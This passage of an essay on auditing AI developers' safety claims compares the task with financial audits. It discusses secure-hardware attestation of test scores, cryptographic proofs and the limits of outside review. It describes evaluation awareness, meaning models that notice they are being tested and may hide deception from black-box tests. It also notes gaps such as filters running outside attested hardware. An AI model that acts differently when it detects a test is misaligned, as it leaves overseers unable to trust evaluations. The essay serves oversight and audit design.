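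Assessors sometimes can't reach a conclusion and, like accountants, can decline to give one. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs referred so often to being in a test.

### Running an agreed test in secure hardware

Engineers can do more to verify the narrowest claim, that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The usual obstacle is that the developer won't share the model's weights, and the assessor won't share the test questions because the developer could train the model on them.

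Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. It works in four steps:

1. The assessor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The secure hardware produces a signed message identifying the software in the sealed area. Both sides check it, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
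3. The sealed area runs the test and publishes the score together with hashes, the short codes that also hold a Merkle tree together. One hash identifies the model and another the test, and a signature from the hardware ties them to the score.
4. When someone later uses the model inside similar hardware, they can check that its hash matches that of the tested one.

The last step addresses whether the model an assessor tested is the one the company uses, a problem that Brundage and colleagues associate with the highest grade of audit. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so users could see that the old score no longer applied. They would not see a change to a filter that runs outside the sealed area.

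Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $5.80 on the prototype, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor, and took about 110 times as long. At those rates, a test that uses a million tokens would cost $58 and take six days on the prototype, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the ordinary processor.

A large developer could easily afford the expense, but the size of the model is a serious obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress even a small Llama model. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while a less compressed copy running on the graphics processor scored 58.9%. They think newer secure graphics processors could cut the extra cost to about five times, though at the time these processors could not jointly run a model too big for one of them.

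Everyone also has to trust the maker of the secure hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, which develops AI models itself. Running the test on several makers' hardware would reduce that dependence, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the secrets.

A developer could remove the need to trust the hardware by publishing a cryptographic proof that a model with a given hash produced the stated answers. The proof would keep the weights private, much as newer proofs of reserves keep customers' balances private. Schnabl and colleagues describe this method as orders of magnitude slower, which makes it impractical for large models unless it becomes much faster.

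Both methods would catch a company that altered a score, but neither would show whether the test was worth running. A developer could get a flawless certificate for an easy test. Counting the answers to Anthropic's staff survey on secure hardware would not have fixed its faults, which were in the questions. Running a test inside a secure chip would also not stop a model from recognising it. Proof of reserves has a similar gap when it leaves out what the exchange owes.

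### Who can force the truth out?

FTX's customers could test the exchange without an auditor by asking for their money back, because the exchange then had to hand over the coins. The run in November 2022 badly hurt customers who were slow to ask, but it showed in less than a week whether FTX could repay its customers, a question that two audit firms had left open for years.

Someone who doubts an AI developer's safety claims can cancel their subscription, but this only costs the company a little revenue and doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Many of the people at risk aren't customers. If criminals used a model to help start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have had an account. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders bear the risks of these systems but have "little ability to scrutinize or contest" them.

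Anthropic's shareholders can now sell their shares, which lets some outsiders put pressure on the company. But a share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Small accidents are the closest thing to an early warning. Incidents during testing led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk, and the Hugging Face hack alarmed people who had never read a system card. But these warnings help only if companies notice and report them, and the filter gap lasted eleven months. A rare and severe danger may also produce no small accidents first.

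### If a claim can't be verified, why check it?

Outside review of a forecast arguably does more harm than good. The reviewer can't establish that the risk is low, and readers may become less cautious when they see an independent reviewer's name on the report, as FTX's investors did when they saw a clean audit opinion.

Leaving the forecast to the company is worse than the risk that an outside review will give false comfort. The harder a claim is to check, the more it depends on judgement, and a developer's judgement about its own product most needs a second opinion. METR couldn't prove Anthropic's risk estimate right or wrong in its reviews, but it did find that some of the evidence behind the estimate was weak.

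Evaluation awareness strengthens the case for giving assessors deeper access to models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that testing a model only from the outside is becoming less reliable for detecting dangers such as deception. Apollo tests models and would benefit from better access, but the finding that models rarely mention what their internal activity reveals supports its argument. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also recommends that governments ensure models' reasoning stays readable and strengthen the safeguards that operate after release. The second recommendation seems especially wise because it doesn't depend on finding every problem before release.

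Developers could make their safety claims easier to verify by making them narrower. No amount of access would let an assessor confirm that a model is safe, but an assessor with the right access could check in a few weeks whether a filter was running on every route into the model and how many of 10,000 agreed test requests it blocked.
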